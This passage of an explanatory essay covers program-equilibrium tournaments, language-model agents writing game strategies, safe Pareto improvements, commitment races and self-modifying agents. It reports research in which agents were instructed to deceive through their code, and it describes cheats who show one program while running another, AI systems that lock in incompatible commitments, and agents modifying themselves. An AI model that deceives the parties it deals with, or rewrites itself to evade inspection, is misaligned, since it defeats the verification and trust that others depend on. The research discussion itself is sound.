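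TatForTit won 32 of the other runs. It defected against CheeseBot in round 98, and both programs defected from then on, so TatForTit won that match by 298 points to 293. If both had cooperated to the end, each would have scored 300. Because the contest rewarded rank, a program could again benefit from a lower score if its rival lost more points.

DavidMonRoBot came closer to implementing a decision theory than anything in Mennen's contest. It simulated the consequences of cooperating and of defecting in the current round, then chose the move with the higher total score. This is essentially a causal calculation, because in a repeated game a player's current move affects what the opponent does later. CDT can therefore recommend cooperation here, so the contest doesn't distinguish it from rival theories. Another entry, Pip, used almost 500 lines of code to build a tree of possible futures and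 choose the branch with the highest score. It never survived the first stage and always defected against its own copy. The two entries evidently differed in how well their authors had modelled the opponents, not in their theory of choice.

### A contest settled by proof

Duclaux and colleagues proved the result of each match instead of running it, so bugs and time limits didn't affect their contest. They used the eight programs from their transparency experiments, including some from Mennen's contest. One of them, DBot, simulates its opponent against DefectBot and makes the opposite move. It therefore cooperates with DefectBot and defects against its own copy. One of Mennen's entrants admitted to both of these faults. Another program, EBot, defects against anything that cooperates with DefectBot. Against other opponents, it cooperates if they cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program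 that simulates its opponent and copies that opponent's move.

The payoffs were 3, 2, 0 and −1. If each program plays all eight once, including a copy of itself, the proved results give DupocBot 15 points, TitForTatBot 13, OBot 11, CooperateBot, CupodBot and EBot 7 each, DefectBot 6 and DBot 0.

Duclaux and colleagues were more interested in equilibria than scores. They let each player randomise over programs and found 21 extreme equilibria, the corner points from which one can construct all the others. These fall into three groups.

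| Group | Extreme equilibria | Chance that both cooperate | Payoff to each | Programs used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full cooperation** | 16 | 1 | 2 | DupocBot, alone or with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both |
| **Partial cooperation** | 1 | 11/18 | 1.5 | CooperateBot (1/2), OBot (1/3), EBot (1/6) |
| **Full defection** | 4 | 0 | 0 | DefectBot, alone or with OBot |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. No other program appears in all of them. To see why some DupocBots are necessary, suppose your opponent plays CooperateBot with probability *c* and DupocBot otherwise. You get 2 by cooperating. If you switch to DefectBot, you get 3 from CooperateBot and 0 from DupocBot, or 3*c* on average. Switching doesn't help as long as *c* is at most two thirds, so in this example your opponent must play DupocBot with probability at least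 one third.

TitForTatBot can partly replace DupocBot, since it also defects against DefectBot. But OBot exploits TitForTatBot, so some DupocBot is still needed to deter OBot. The mix that deters both with the least DupocBot is CooperateBot with probability 2/3, TitForTatBot with 2/9 and DupocBot with 1/9. Against this mix, DefectBot earns 2/3 × 3 = 2. OBot cooperates with CooperateBot and exploits TitForTatBot, so it earns 2/3 × 2 + 2/9 × 3 = 2. Neither earns more than the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation.

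Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, but when Duclaux and colleagues simulated evolution, as in their transparency experiments, all 1,000 randomly drawn starting populations reached full cooperation. In 955 of them, CooperateBot, DupocBot and TitForTatBot all survived. They cooperate with each other, so they earn the same and none drives out the others. DupocBot's final share ranged from 15% to 100%.

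The result depends slightly on which programs are available and on what is assumed about the two undecided pairings. With two troll programs added, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. One of the trolls cooperates with everyone except DupocBot, so it gives DefectBot 3 points and DupocBot none, which can hold DupocBot back when it is rare. Adding two more programs, including CIMCIC, brought the figure back to 100%, because CIMCIC cooperates much as DupocBot does but the troll cooperates with it. With the original eight programs and the opposite assumption about the undecided pairings, 95.9% of populations reached full cooperation, and the other 41 were still defecting when the simulation ended.

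These results show how well conditional cooperation can do when a program reliably finds the proofs it needs, which no program in Mennen's contest did. The results are also not a comparison of decision theories, because none of the eight programs refers to the payoffs.

### Programs written by language models

Mennen's entrants struggled to write code that could analyze other code. Language models can do some of this analysis. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. When the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, the model was still right 84% of the time, so it wasn't relying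 only on labels such as "Tit for Tat". Much stronger models have appeared since. The task was narrow, though, because a program can find out how a deterministic opponent treats CooperateBot by running it.

Next, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play each other. They gave the agents three kinds of instructions:

- **Selfish** agents were to maximise their own payoff.
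- **Cooperative** agents were to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone.
- **Deceptive** agents were to use deception where it helped, including in how their code looked.

Each match had ten stages. At every stage, both agents wrote a new program after seeing the opponent's previous program and the results so far. The programs received each other's code and played ten rounds of a game. The two games were the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect red and blue coins on a grid. In the Coin Game, a player earns 1 point for taking a coin of their own colour and loses 2 points if the opponent takes one of that colour.

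All three types of agent generally did best against cooperative agents. The selfish and deceptive agents exploited cooperative agents to some extent, but the deceptive agents didn't substantially outscore their opponents. The programs examined the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, often ending up as variants of Tit for Tat. The agents had less need for programs that read code, because they could study the opponent's last program themselves and the new program could respond to what happened during the ten rounds.

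Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to simulate evolution among the three types. Selfish agents took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either cooperative or deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mixture. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner use the term "approximate program equilibria" loosely for these outcomes, since the simulation compares only three sets of instructions and can't establish that no other program would earn more.

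*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model as an approximate interpreter. The model reads the opponent's program, writes a reply and revises it in response to error messages and payoffs. Then the other player does the same. With o4-mini, this method quickly found the best outcome in three games where both players always receive the same payoff. In a harder task, where two agents had to meet on a grid to collect food, the results varied widely and got worse in the later stages.

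None of these tasks gives a player a reason to exploit the other. The method would probably not produce cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, because the finished programs don't read each other's code. The model reads the opponent's program beforehand, while that program stays fixed, and defecting is the best reply to any fixed move.

### Strategies written in prose

Glass replaces programs with short documents in ordinary English. It has nine entries. In each round, a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads two of them and decides whether the first player, the dictator, shares a sum of money equally or takes all of it. Every entry plays both roles against every entry, including itself. Extra money is worth less the more a player already has. With a sum of 60, the payoffs over a pair of rounds form a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the benefit of receiving one share offsets the loss from giving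 about five.

The table lists the entries from first place to last, with the number of times each one shared and received a share.

| Entry | Shares with | Gave | Received |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mirror** | anyone who would share with it | 8 | 8 |
| **Cooperation coalition** | cooperators, unless they are too generous | 3 | 7 |
| **Chivalry** | anyone who would share with an unconditional sharer | 5 | 7 |
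| **Conditional cooperator** | anyone who reciprocates | 7 | 7 |
| **Anti-exploiter** | anyone who seems kind | 8 | 7 |
| **Universalizability** | anyone whose copies would share with each other | 8 | 7 |
| **Intelligence** | anyone whose choice depends on the recipient | 7 | 6 |
| **Generous** | everyone | 9 | 5 |
| **Selfish** | no one | 0 | 1 |

Mirror is a prose version of FairBot. When it meets its own copy, sharing and taking are both consistent with its rule. FairBot needs Löb's theorem to settle this, but here the language model picked sharing for both Mirrors. Using a model makes the contest easy to run, but the result depends partly on the model's judgement.

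The contest also gives evidence on whether a program should exploit CooperateBot. Conditional cooperator takes everything from Generous and gains about 0.7 units of utility. But Chivalry punishes this by refusing to share with it, so it loses about 3.4. Mirror shares with Generous, so Chivalry shares with Mirror. Without Chivalry in the field, exploiting Generous would have increased a program's utility.

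Language models also differ in the strategies they write. *Not a Monolith* (2026) compares strategies from several Chinese models and finds that their cooperative equilibria vary by laboratory.

### How the field decides the ranking

An entry that always defects did very differently from one contest to the next.

| Contest | Entry that always defected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Mennen's, over 100 reruns** | selbram's program | second of 21 |
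| **Repeated game with simulation** | DefectBot | out at the first stage every time |
| **Duclaux and colleagues' eight programs** | DefectBot | seventh of eight on total points |
| **Glass's prose strategies** | Selfish | last of nine |

In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, LaVictoire's CDT program always defects too. But Mennen's contest is only weak evidence for CDT, and Duclaux and colleagues' results are only weak evidence against it, because the outcomes differed according to how many of the other entries punished defection. A CDT programmer who knew the other entries in advance would have submitted a mostly defecting program to Mennen's contest and DupocBot to Duclaux and colleagues' tournament.

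Entrants also knew which game their programs would play. They could work out a good strategy beforehand and write it into the code, so the program didn't need a general method of choosing. LaVictoire's imaginary contest keeps the games secret until the programs are final, which forces each author to submit something closer to a decision theory.

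## Agent-design questions the tournaments leave out

Someone designing an agent for use outside a tournament can't rely on the conditions that a tournament organiser sets before the first match. In a tournament, everyone submits by the same deadline, each file counts as one player, and the code that the opponent reads is the code that runs. The Prisoner's Dilemma also gives the programs an obvious result to aim for, since both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

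### Two good outcomes and no agreement

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes a Scheduling Game. Two people send AI assistants to arrange a meeting, which takes place only if both assistants pick the same slot.

| Slots picked | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Both pick slot 1** | 3 | 1 |
| **Both pick slot 2** | 1 | 3 |
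| **Both pick slot 3** | 1 | 1 |
| **Different slots** | 0 | 0 |

Meeting in slot 1 and meeting in slot 2 are both efficient, meaning that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other. Player 1 prefers slot 1 and player 2 prefers slot 2.

A version of FairBot for this game picks slot 1 if PA proves that the opponent picks slot 1, and otherwise picks slot 3. Two copies of it meet in slot 1, by the usual Löbian circle. Two copies of a version with slot 2 in place of slot 1 meet in slot 2 for the same reason, and both pairs are program equilibria. Löb's theorem doesn't help the authors choose between them. If each author submits the version that favours their own side, neither program finds its proof, so both pick slot 3 and get 1 point each.

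They get even that much only because both authors chose slot 3 as the fallback. Suppose instead that each program looks for a proof that the opponent picks its author's favourite slot, then for a proof that the opponent picks the other author's favourite, and insists on its own author's favourite if it finds neither. The level-by-level method gives this result:

| Level | Player 1's program | Player 2's program |
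|---|---|---|
| **0** | slot 1 | slot 2 |
| **1** | slot 2 | slot 1 |
| **2 and above** | slot 1 | slot 2 |

Both programs give way at level 1, so they miss each other there too. In the actual match both insist and get nothing.

An author can have good reasons to submit a stubborn program. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' example, each author thinks the opponent's program probably picks its own favourite slot unless it faces one exact text, a program that always picks the other slot. The best reply is to submit that exact text. If both authors do this, they get 0 each because their beliefs are wrong, although both chose sensibly given those beliefs.

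Folk theorems don't solve this problem, because they only list the outcomes that an equilibrium can produce. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that agreeing on one of these outcomes may require the players to agree about what would happen without a deal. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each hopes that the other will swerve. If each is confident that the other will swerve, neither wants to toss a coin to decide who does.

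### Improving a game without predicting it

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the players' instructions that leaves nobody worse off, however the game would otherwise have gone. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces the idea with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country appoints a representative, who chooses whether to bring an army and whether to demand the desert. Bringing an army is better whatever the other side does, so both representatives bring one by default. If both then demand the desert, the countries go to war.

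The countries can instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home and to treat conflicting unarmed demands as if they were as bad as a war. The table shows the countries' real payoffs.

| Who demands the desert | With armies | Without armies |
|---|---|---|
| **Both** | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| **Only country 1** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Only country 2** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Neither** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

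For the representatives, the new game has the same payoffs as the old one. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives never choose a strictly dominated option and that they play structurally identical games the same way. Each representative therefore makes a demand in the new game exactly when they would have in the old one, and the new instructions change only the consequences of a clash. If each side demands the desert with probability ¼, for example, a clash has probability 1/16, and the new instructions raise each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1. Neither country needs to know these probabilities to see that the new instructions can't make it worse off.

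The deal works only if the representatives act as if an unarmed clash were terrible. If they valued it at its true payoff of 1, demanding would strictly dominate refraining, so both would always demand and each country would get 1. A country that had expected to get the desert unopposed, for a payoff of 2, would reject the deal.

Each country must also make its instructions conditional on the other's, or the other country could send an army against an unarmed opponent. Programs that read each other's code can enforce this condition, and Oesterheld and Conitzer show that safe Pareto improvements can be program equilibria.

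Many games have no improvement of this simple kind, and under Oesterheld and Conitzer's assumptions, determining whether one exists is NP-complete. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find more improvements by letting the players pay each other. In one version of Chicken, if player 1 dares and player 2 swerves, they get 5 and 1. If both dare, they get −9 each. Player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 8 points and player 2 nothing. Conceding is strictly dominated, so player 2 would never do it voluntarily, but it produces 8 points that the players can share. They agree to play Chicken with tokens marked "dare" and "swerve", and to let the tokens determine what they really do. If player 1's token is "dare" and player 2's is "swerve", player 2 really concedes and player 1 hands over 3 of the 8 points, so they get 5 and 3. Similar arrangements for the other outcomes turn every original payoff *v*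 into ½*v* + 2½. This preserves the structure of the game and raises the payoff when both dare from −9 to −2.

DiGiovanni and colleagues consider players who do have beliefs about what the opponent will submit. Their programs can renegotiate:

1. Check whether the opponent's program can renegotiate too. If it can't, play a default program against it.
2. Otherwise, work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
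3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that outcome, carry it out.
4. If they don't, do what the default program would have done.

In the Scheduling Game, two programs that stick to their defaults would choose different slots, but if both propose slot 3 instead, they get 1 each. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that adding renegotiation never lowers a player's expected payoff if the player is certain that opponents won't punish it.

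Programs may still disagree about which improvement to propose, since player 1 would like to replace a failed meeting with slot 1 and player 2 with slot 2. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by letting each program name a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the opponent's set. Under further assumptions about beliefs, players have no reason to refuse an outcome that gives each of them the lowest payoff they could get in any efficient outcome. In the Scheduling Game this payoff is 1 each, so they can avoid getting nothing, but the method can't guarantee them more than 1.

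The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies conflict between AI systems, builds on this result in its research agenda. It also identifies a flaw in the published algorithm, which offers the fallback outcome unconditionally and so invites opponents to exploit it.

### Racing to commit

The deadline in a program game prevents an author from seeing the opponent's program before submitting. Without it, player 1 could publish "always slot 1" early. Player 2's best response would then be to accept slot 1, which gives player 1 a payoff of 3 and player 2 a payoff of 1. Player 2 would rather publish "always slot 2" first, so each player has a reason to hurry.

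Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this could be disastrous for agents that choose purely by expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to a commitment it believes, because resisting would make things worse. Other agents know this, so they try to commit before they learn what anyone else has committed to. Being first in clock time doesn't matter, because an agent that thinks longer may work out its opponent's commitment and then feel bound to adapt to it, much as an agent that could simulate Newcomb's predictor ended up with $1,000.

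The danger is that agents will commit before they have thought carefully. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies. They use different formulas to decide which demands are reasonable. When they meet years later, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and neither can back down.

An agent can discourage excessive demands by accepting them only some of the time. Suppose two agents are dividing $10 and you consider $5 each fair. If the other agent demands $6, you agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand is then worth slightly less than $5 on average to the other agent, so committing to it early gains nothing. This works well if both agents agree about what is fair. But if each honestly thinks it deserves $6, each regards $4 as the other's fair share and accepts a demand for $6 with a probability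 slightly below 2/3, so more than a third of the deals fail.

Conditional commitments are another way to limit the damage from incompatible demands. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, before either can verify what the other has done. Each could have added the condition that, if the other side has locked in an incompatible demand, both will accept the result of a simulated war rather than fight a real one. This is a form of renegotiation, and it doesn't require the two sides to agree on a fair division.

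However, milder consequences may tempt both sides to take more risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes an agent that demands 60% whether or not its opponent agrees to the condition, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the opponent would refuse. It is still unclear which of these comparisons an opponent should care about. DiGiovanni and colleagues' theorems also assume that the players commit independently. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, unpublished work suggests that the core argument holds without this assumption, but nobody has checked it precisely.

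Commitment races are especially awkward for UDT. An agent that adopts UDT in effect makes all its commitments at once, based on whatever it believed at the start, when it may not have thought of some possibilities. For example, it might commit to "slot 1 or nothing" before realizing that slot 3 exists. *Open-minded updatelessness* proposes that the agent revise its original beliefs to include the new possibility, then reconsider its plan from those revised beliefs. This would let the agent drop the foolish commitment without giving up commitments in general. It is less clear how the proposal should treat an opponent's commitment that the agent discovers by reasoning, since adapting to such discoveries is what makes agents vulnerable in a race.

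### Acting before a proof arrives

DupocBot either finds a proof or runs out of budget, so it treats a claim that is almost certainly true the same as one it knows nothing about. Suppose an opponent makes the same move as DupocBot unless a certain remote digit of π is a 7, in which case it makes the opposite move. DupocBot's budget is far too small to work out the digit. If all ten digits are equally likely, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. DupocBot defects because it has no proof. It would also defect in its thousandth match against an opponent of this kind, because it has no memory.

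To do better, a program needs probabilities for mathematical statements that it hasn't yet proved or refuted. Logical induction is one method of assigning them. As Levine explains, it treats each statement as a stock whose price on a given day is its current probability, while a slow process of deduction keeps adding proved theorems. The prices must be set so that no trader who uses a reasonably fast algorithm and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits.

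This condition forces the prices to reflect patterns that nobody has proved. If the market kept giving a probability of 0.5 to statements of the form "this digit is a 7" when only a tenth of them turned out to be true, a trader could profit indefinitely by selling these stocks, so the prices have to fall towards 0.1. Similarly, a program could become confident that its opponent will cooperate before it has a proof.

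Reflective oracles address a different problem, in which two agents each need to know the probability of the other's move. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a randomising program is to give a certain output, even if the program consults the oracle itself. A program could ask whether it is more likely than not to cooperate and then do the opposite. The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering "yes" and "no" with equal probability, so the program cooperates half the time. With such an oracle, agents can calculate expected payoffs against each other without an infinite regress. If each agent also treats the other's move as fixed, as CDT does, they play a Nash equilibrium, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means that both defect. The oracle makes the agents' beliefs consistent, but it doesn't replace the reasoning that lets FairBots cooperate.

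An agent can also have probabilities and still give bad answers to "what if I did otherwise?". Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of an agent that almost always takes the left path. It believes that it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would probably do other foolish things. It therefore expects going right to turn out badly, and keeps going left even if the right path is better.

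UDT has a further problem when combined with logical induction. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) point out in *Understanding Trust* that a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything. A UDT agent always follows the plan it would have chosen at the start, so it would be acting on those nearly arbitrary prices.

Demski and colleagues want UDT to learn from evidence unless it has a reason not to, and illustrate this with a variant of counterfactual mugging. The predictor asks for $10 on heads and pays $100 on tails if you would have paid on heads. The coin has an unknown bias, but you see some practice tosses first. If the predictor considers only what you would do after seeing these particular tosses, you should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over all the practice tosses you might have seen, you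 should ignore the tosses and pay. UDT gets both cases right when the uncertainty is about a coin. They don't yet know how to get the same behaviour when the uncertainty is about mathematics, partly because it isn't clear what counts as an observation when an agent is only thinking.

### Where the agent ends

In Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, the world is a short program that the agent can read in full. *Embedded Agency* contrasts this situation with real life by describing two characters. Alexei plays a video game that he sees through a screen, controls with buttons and can hold entirely in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence. She is smaller than that world, so she can't store a complete model of it, and nothing marks which parts of it depend on her decision.

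Suppose two tournament entries are each ten lines long, written by different people in different programming languages, and both send a description of the game to the same language model and return its answer. CliqueBot's test would classify them as different programs. But if the model gives the same answer to both descriptions, the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation, worth 2 to each side, and mutual defection, worth 1. We could take each file to be the agent and the model to be a part of the world that it consults, or we could take the model to be the agent, in which case it is playing against itself. Tournament rules treat each file as a separate agent, but that may not be the boundary that matters for the decision.

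Identical code also doesn't settle whether one robot should act as if it controlled another, since the two may have different memories. *Embedded Agency* asks this question about the easier case where their experiences are the same too. The answer depends on what the robot counts as part of itself, and none of the decision theories gives a rule for deciding that.

The most useful formal results here are the proof-based versions of UDT, which don't need a list of copies, but the agent has to know the world's code to find its proofs. *Embedded Agency* informally surveys the difficulties and leaves the general problem open. It also says that an agent made of parts may not have a single goal. An agent that wants to save the world might create a subsystem to make money, and the subsystem might then pursue money even when doing so harms the world. A tournament entry doesn't have this problem because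 its author writes it to maximise one score.

### Can you trust the code?

FairBot's opponents are programs a few lines long, whereas a modern AI system is a trained network with an enormous number of parameters. Levine notes that even the engineers who design such systems often can't understand how they reason, except by reading the text the systems produce while thinking. Newer models can increasingly reason without producing such text. A proof-searching program like FairBot would probably find no proof that a trained network will cooperate, so it would defect.

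DupocBot cooperates only with opponents whose cooperation it can verify. Critch and colleagues think that if DupocBots are common, this gives programmers a useful incentive to write code that others can analyse. They also argue that Löb's theorem could apply to agents that don't use formal logic. Such an agent would need a way to derive new beliefs from old ones, a language that can describe computations, and the ability to reason about its own derivations and how much computation they take. Critch and colleagues expect highly general reasoners to have these abilities. But an opponent would still have to verify that a trained network acts on its conclusions as reliably as DupocBot does.

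Suppose the code is easy to read, but players can show one program and run another. Everyone shows CliqueBot. Honest players run it, and cheats run DefectBot. Let *s* be the probability that the other player is honest.

- An honest player gets 2 from an honest opponent and 0 from a cheat, or 2*s* on average.
- A cheat gets 3 from an honest opponent and 1 from another cheat, or 3*s* + (1 − *s*) = 2*s* + 1 on average.

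Cheating is better than honesty by one point whatever *s* is, so the players are back in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, choosing between honesty and cheating.

Even imperfect inspections can change this. If everyone else is honest, an inspection exposes a cheat with probability *c*, and the opponent defects after an exposure, the cheat expects *c* + 3(1 − *c*) = 3 − 2*c* points. That is no more than the 2 points for honesty if *c* is at least one half.

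Critch and colleagues imagine how two institutions could use inspections. Each one studies the other's policies, culture and staff, and confirms that the other would cooperate if it knew that its counterpart would. Both then sign a "cooperative affidavit", a document predicting that they will cooperate. Nobody enforces it, but each institution can see that the other has read the prediction and has reason to believe it, so both cooperate and the prediction comes true. The reasoning is circular in the same harmless way as the proof that two FairBots cooperate. However, it depends on the inspectors having seen how the institutions really work, and staff and culture are easier to fake or change than a text file.

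Renegotiation requires an even more thorough inspection. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that each player has to verify how the other's program would have responded to different programs, not only what it will do in this match. Otherwise a player might fear that its willingness to compromise had led the opponent to demand more. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an agent gives its successor so that threats will target that goal instead of what the agent cares about. It might be easier to check, because an opponent may need to verify only that the agent had added it.

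### Agents that rewrite themselves

An inspection also becomes worthless if the agent rewrites itself afterward. LaVictoire's contest bans self-modification, but an opponent facing an AI system that can edit its own code needs to know whether the system would want to. A CDT agent often would. In Newcomb's problem, for example, it would turn itself into a one-boxer before the predictor made its prediction, if it could.

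Demski and colleagues say that an agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't choose to modify that self when given the chance. The logical agents of earlier work struggle to meet this standard because of Löb's theorem. An agent that relies on PA may want a successor that acts whenever PA proves the act safe. To approve this successor, the agent would have to prove that every act PA proves safe really is safe. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this only about acts it already proves safe, so the agent can't give its successor general permission to act on new proofs. The theorem that makes FairBots cooperate therefore also prevents an agent from trusting another agent just like itself. This obstacle doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning, so Demski and colleagues study agents that maximise expected utility.

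They prove results for both of Wei Dai's versions of UDT. The revised version, UDT 1.1, chooses a whole policy at once. If payoffs depend only on how the agent behaves, not on whether it modifies itself to behave that way, then any policy that includes self-modification has an equivalent that produces the same behaviour without it. UDT 1.1 therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof is short because the agent plans everything in advance, which a realistic agent can't do, and so has no later decisions to trust.

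Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, chooses one act at a time, which can give it a reason to modify itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or green button, forgets which it pressed, and then presses again, knowing that it is the second try. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it believes its other press is red with probability *r*, pressing red has an expected value of 5*r* dollars and pressing green 10(1 − *r*). It therefore presses red if *r* is above two thirds, and could end up with $5. Such an agent would benefit from modifying itself to always press green.

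If no such coordination problems arise, UDT 1.0 also has no reason to modify itself. Demski and colleagues' most realistic theorem covers an agent that knows it will follow UDT 1.0 later but doesn't know which actions it will take. The theorem makes two strong assumptions. Each self-modification can change only one future response, and the agent must value its future choice at least as highly as if it already knew what the choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and they describe their results as preliminary sketches.

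Even a complete theorem of this kind would only show that the agent doesn't want to change. An opponent would still have to verify that the agent follows UDT and that nobody else can alter it.

### The case for an idealised game

Defenders of program games can reply that they never meant the games as blueprints. Levine calls the FairBot theorem a proof of concept. It shows that two selfish programs can cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma without being copies or risking exploitation, and one example is enough to prove this. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that exact code-reading is an idealisation, but suggest that the results could still be useful where people can make conditional commitments. For example, countries could pass climate laws that take effect only if other countries pass suitable laws too.

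This is a good defence against the complaint that program games are unrealistic, but it works better for some assumptions than for others. Critch and colleagues' programs still usually cooperate when they can prove only that the other program is very likely to cooperate, so certainty isn't essential. Honest disclosure is, because without it or any inspections, cheating always scores one point more.

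Critch and colleagues add that ordinary game theory makes a similar assumption. For players to reach a Nash equilibrium in a game they play only once, each needs some way of knowing what the other will do. Players who understand each other that well could often use that understanding to reveal commitments and do better than the equilibrium. The comparison is only partly fair, because a Nash equilibrium requires you to know only what your opponent will do. To cooperate with you safely in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish opponent also has to know how you would respond if it switched to another program.
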